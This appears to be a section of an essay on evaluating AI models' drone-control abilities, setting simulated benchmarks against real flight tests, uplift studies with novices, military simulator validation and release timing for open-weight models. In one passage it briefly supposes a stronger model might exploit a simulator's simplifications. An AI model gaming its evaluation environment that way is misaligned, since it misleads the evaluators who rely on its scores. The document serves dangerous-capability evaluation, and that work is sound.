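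Release schedules are a serious problem for laboratory trials. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Drone flights are much quicker. If each takes ten minutes, including the time to set up again, 30 flights take five hours. Once evaluators have an aircraft and a course ready, they could fit those flights into the days or weeks between a model's completion and its release.

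### Would flight tests spread dangerous know-how?

Evaluations can help the people they are meant to warn about. In the discussion under *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon Labs conceded that evaluations are "for sure dual use" but leaned towards "better to know". A participant worried that whoever was behind might deliberately try to catch up, starting a race over something nobody had been thinking about. Holder keeps DroneBench's code private, partly so that developers don't try to improve their models on those particular tasks.

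This objection applies to simulators at least as much as to flights. A developer can run a published simulator millions of times to train a model, but can learn very little from a report that 15 of 30 flights succeeded. Flight logs are more sensitive, because engineers can use them to make a simulator more realistic. Evaluators could therefore publish success rates and the general causes of failure, and keep the programs and logs private. Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing before authorising it. A similar board could review drone results.

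A harmless flight would also add little to what the public can already see. MonoRace has beaten the times of three former world champion pilots. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin professor demonstrates AI-powered drone that follows person through dense forest* describes a 44-second video of a Purdue University drone following someone through a forest without GPS. The professor first claimed that his team had built every layer from scratch, then acknowledged using several open-source tools after a drone publication spotted their names on the screen. A demonstration like this attracts attention without showing how often the drone fails or who wrote which part of its software, so evaluators who accept the risk of publicity should at least count the failures.

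### Harmless flight and weapons testing

AI evaluators need to find out whether software that works in a simulator also works in the air, and they can learn much of the answer from harmless tasks. This is a more modest goal than testing battlefield software, which Anthropic was discussing when it said that nothing substitutes for hardware testing. Anyone who fully met that standard would be developing a weapon.

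Some of these tasks already exist. NIST, the US standards agency, validated 20 standard methods for testing drones and their remote pilots' skill, according to its *2021.10 UTAC Conference, Guardian Centers, Perry, GA*. More recently, a German government agency ran a 14-month contest for drones that follow instructions in ordinary language. Lupa.cz's *Český dron, který poslouchá na slovo, uspěl v Německu* reports that in the final the drones had to fly without GPS or a pilot's help. In one task, the drone had to deliver a medical kit to a person in a red T-shirt who was acting injured and was partly hidden behind a building.

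The distinction between harmless and harmful tasks isn't perfect, since a program that can find an injured person may also find someone who is hiding. A surrogate task is more informative the more it resembles the dangerous one, but a program that succeeds at it is also easier to misuse. Evaluators could reasonably rule out deliberate collisions, imitation weapons and the tracking of anyone who hasn't agreed to it. They would then learn little about how software performs when someone tries to evade it, but that gap is probably worth accepting.

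### What simulation does better

The best argument for staying in the simulator is the number of tests it allows. Anthropic's vehicle task alone involved 540 launches for each of five models, or 2,700 in all. At ten minutes each, the same number of real flights would take 450 hours, more than 11 working weeks, even if nothing broke. Real flights also couldn't expose each model to identical gusts of wind.

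Anthropic calls Andon Labs' simulated tasks an improvement over Project Fetch, which was entirely physical. Developers who fly their drones also depend on simulation. MonoRace learned to race in a simplified simulator because it needed millions of attempts and then won a real competition.

Evaluators can simulate every model on every task and fly a small sample, without repeating all 2,700 launches. The flights are needed only to check how far the simulated results can be trusted.

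Butler and colleagues recommend something similar for civilian drones: test sites that combine physical and digital tests, increase the difficulty in stages, and include realistic failures. An evaluator could add such failures cheaply by covering part of a camera lens or using a partly drained battery, to test whether the program can cope with ordinary faults.

### Holder's comparison with biology

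Holder thinks helping novices build dangerous drones is a less serious problem than helping them with biology. He believes that a biological weapon could do almost limitless harm, which a single drone could not, and that drone control is easier to learn than biology. If he is right about both, physical drone trials may deserve less money than laboratory ones.

The first part of his argument is sound for one drone, but someone who has a working program can copy it onto many. A rough formula shows what then limits the harm:

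expected harm = drones launched × share that succeed × harm per success

Each extra drone costs money and has to reach its target, whereas a virus can multiply without further effort from the attacker. The harm from drones therefore has a practical limit that contagious disease lacks, even if that limit is high for a large group.

The formula also gives a reason to run real flight tests. If the real success rate is 50% instead of 80%, expected harm falls by more than a third. In biology, a single success could be catastrophic, so whether the chance is 5% or 8% matters less than whether it is close to zero. An accurate success rate is more useful for drones than for biology, and much easier to obtain.

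The evidence on skill is mixed. Holder contrasts a few hundred lines of well-documented code with years in a wet lab, and the Purdue team's use of open-source tools fits his view. Anyone can buy the A1 and have it follow them, but this doesn't settle how much skill it takes to make a drone follow a stranger, because the A1 tracks people more reliably when they wear a positioning watch.

More ambitious flights still seem to require specialists. Each finalist team in the German contest received €500,000 to develop its system. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) writes that drone systems that combine images with reasoning in language are still largely limited to simulations and demonstrations. He adds that the best object-recognition models small enough for devices such as drones perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Holder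 is probably right about basic flight control, but his argument is weaker for a complete mission in an unfamiliar place.

Holder worries more about AI models that can retune or redirect a drone themselves than about novices' lack of skill. The relevant measure of that danger is the model's own success rate, which evaluators can test in flight without recruiting anyone.

### Righetti's regular trials

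Righetti doesn't think companies can run a trial as thorough as Active Site's for every new model. He proposes they keep using fast benchmarks for each release, while researchers run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. If a trial showed that models with a certain score gave novices little help, a developer could interpret the next model's score with more confidence. Testing several models in one trial would also save money, because most costs are fixed. Companies could pool the funding, or government AI institutes could run the trials.

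Under Righetti's proposal, a company may release a model before the next trial only if it can still meaningfully reverse the decision. When people use a model through the company's own service, the company can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

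Drones fit the first part of the proposal well. The simulator would be the fast benchmark, and flights would check it. Since 30 flights take only hours, evaluators could fly a model's programs before release and reserve the twice-yearly schedule for studies with novices.

Reversibility is harder to guarantee with drones, because a company can stop its model from writing more flight software but can't recall programs that users have already saved. A biology novice can also save advice, but loses the model's help with later problems. A finished flight program runs without further help, so delay does more harm with drones than in biology and is harder to justify.

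### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model or force them to accept new safeguards, so Righetti's condition is not met. A trial that finishes six months after release can inform other people's defences but not the release decision.

For models that people can download, the physical check has to come first. That is realistic for a day of drone flights but much less so for a laboratory trial. The check should also cover versions that outsiders have adapted, because a test of the original model could miss improvements people make after downloading it.

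Tests of closed models can give some warning if open models reach the same level later. Suppose a closed model is released just after one trial, the next trial starts six months later, and its results take another two months, so the evidence arrives eight months after release. Developers and governments would have four months to prepare if open models were a year behind, but the evidence would come four months too late if they were only four months behind. These figures are invented, but Anthropic does expect open models to catch up.

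Righetti also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and consider in advance what result would lead them to switch them on. For an open-weight developer, the equivalent is to decide before the flights what result would stop it from publishing the model.

### How the US military checks its simulators

Military testers have faced the same choice between simulation and flight for decades. Under the U.S. Code, operational testing, which means testing in realistic conditions, does not include an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation. An earlier version of the law, quoted in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), barred major weapons programmes from going beyond a low initial rate of production until they had completed operational tests. The National Academies agreed that simulation is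 no substitute for these tests, but discussed how it could help testers design them and interpret the results.

The Pentagon expects three checks before its testers rely on a simulator. Verification asks whether the simulator works as its designers intended. Validation compares it with the real world, and accreditation is an official decision that it is good enough for a particular purpose. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) took effect that December and replaced older memoranda, including ones from 2002 and 2016.

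DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, insists that a simulation should be accredited for its specific intended use. By that standard, approval to use Anthropic's simulator for ranking models would not cover using it to predict how often the models' programs would succeed in real flight.

DOT&E also tells testers to validate the whole system as well as its components, and considers realistic interaction between the parts more important than perfecting each one. In *Project Pilot*, for example, Fable 5 passed the navigation task in software but could not get a real drone from one room to another.

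In a statement carried by Wifcon, a website about government contracting, members of Congress expressed concern that defence programmes were using models "in lieu of real world testing" without completing the three required checks. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing rather than gut it, partly because soldiers may not adopt systems they don't trust.

However, AI evaluators shouldn't copy the military's burden of proof. An army is right to treat an untested weapon as unproven, because it wants to know that the weapon will work. Safety evaluators want to know whether somebody else's drone might work, so the absence of a flight test shouldn't reassure them. They can still borrow the military's practice of comparing a simulator with reality for a stated purpose.

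### A worked check: landing on a marker

In this invented example, a model writes a program to land a small drone on a marker on the floor. The program succeeds on 80% of a very large number of simulated flights. Evaluators then run it on a real drone's onboard computer and fly the drone 30 times from varied starting points. It lands on the marker 15 times.

The real success rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 67%. If the true rate were 80%, a result this poor would occur only about once in 4,000 attempts at the whole check, so the simulator is clearly too generous for this task. The share of simulated success that carries over is:

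real success rate ÷ simulated success rate = 0.50 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.63

Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.80 gives a range for this share of about 0.41 to 0.84. This range is wide, but it rules out both that simulated success is worthless and that it carries over completely. About 100 flights would narrow the interval for the real rate to roughly ten percentage points either way.

It is tempting to multiply every other simulated score by 0.63. But one result fits many different rules. Perhaps the same share of successes always survives, or perhaps the odds of success always fall by the same factor. Here the odds fell from 4 to 1 in simulation to 1 to 1 in flight, a factor of four. The two rules give very different predictions for other tasks:

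| Simulated success on another task | Real success if the same share survives | Real success if the odds fall fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 31% | 20% |
| 99% | 62% | 96% |

Neither rule is well justified, and the causes of the failures are a better guide. If most of the 15 failed landings happened because sunlight on the floor hid the marker, the result is weak evidence about a task that doesn't use the camera. If they happened because air from the rotors disturbed the drone near the floor, the same problem will probably affect other low flights. Evaluators should record the cause of every failure and correct the simulator. They should then check it with new flights, because reusing the first 30 would show only that they had fitted the simulator to those flights.

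Testing a second and third task would help more than many extra landings. If success at flying through a hoop and finding a coloured box also fell by about two-fifths between simulation and real flight, the 0.63 ratio would become a reasonable rough guide to similar indoor tasks, though not to fast outdoor flight.

To learn about a model's typical program, it is better to fly 30 of its programs once each than to fly one program 30 times. Thirty flights of one program give a good estimate for that program, but the model might write a much better or worse one next time. If evaluators flew six programs five times each, the flights of each program would tend to succeed or fail together. With the correction used earlier for Anthropic's launches, and a similarity of 0.5 within each program, those 30 flights would count as about ten, and the interval would widen to roughly 24% to 76%.

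The share of programs that work in simulation and also work on hardware may change from one model to the next. A stronger model might write programs with more margin for error, which would raise the share, but it might also become better at exploiting the simulator's simplifications, which would lower it. Flying programs from both an older and a newer model would show which was happening.

The first 30 flights would also underestimate what a determined user could achieve, because that user would show the model the records of the failed landings and try again. Evaluators should therefore let the model revise its program after those flights, then test the new version on 30 more. If success rose from 50% to 75%, the revision would have closed much of the gap between simulation and real flight within a day.

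### Forecasts and a group without AI

Before the first flight, evaluators should ask people to predict the result and publicly register their answers. Righetti found such predictions a very useful reference point for the Active Site trial, where most forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. Without predictions, people can easily decide afterwards that the result was obvious.

In the landing example, forecasters would see the simulated score of 80% and predict the real score. Suppose drone engineers predicted 45% and AI researchers 75%. The interval of 33% to 67% would include the engineers' forecast but not the researchers'. One task would prove little about either group, but after several, evaluators would know whose judgement to trust about a model nobody has flown. The forecasters should also predict how well novices will do with and without AI, since Holder and Anthropic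 disagree about how scarce the skill is.

Only a study with novices can settle that disagreement. Each participant would get the same ready-made drone and a few days to program it to land on the marker. Half would have AI and the internet, and the other half only the internet, including the open-source code that Holder expects to be enough. Staff would run each program on the drone without knowing which group had written it, and measure where the drone landed. Active Site took a similar precaution by having two coordinators collect the samples and mix the groups together before anyone assessed them.

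If 30% of novices succeeded without AI and 60% with it, the formula used for the biology trial gives:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 40

A trial with eighty people for a few days each would have about half as many participants as Active Site's eight-week trial and take far less of their time. Buying every participant a drone at the A1's price would cost about $64,000. The robot-dog experiment that Ilie and colleagues describe was a much smaller version of the same design.

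The calculation depends on guessing the success rates correctly, and Active Site's researchers guessed badly. They also had to ease a requirement on the second day because so few participants were passing the first exercise. Drone evaluators should begin with a small pilot study to find out how many novices can land on the marker without AI. If nearly all or none of them can, they should change the size of the marker or the time allowed before recruiting the other participants.
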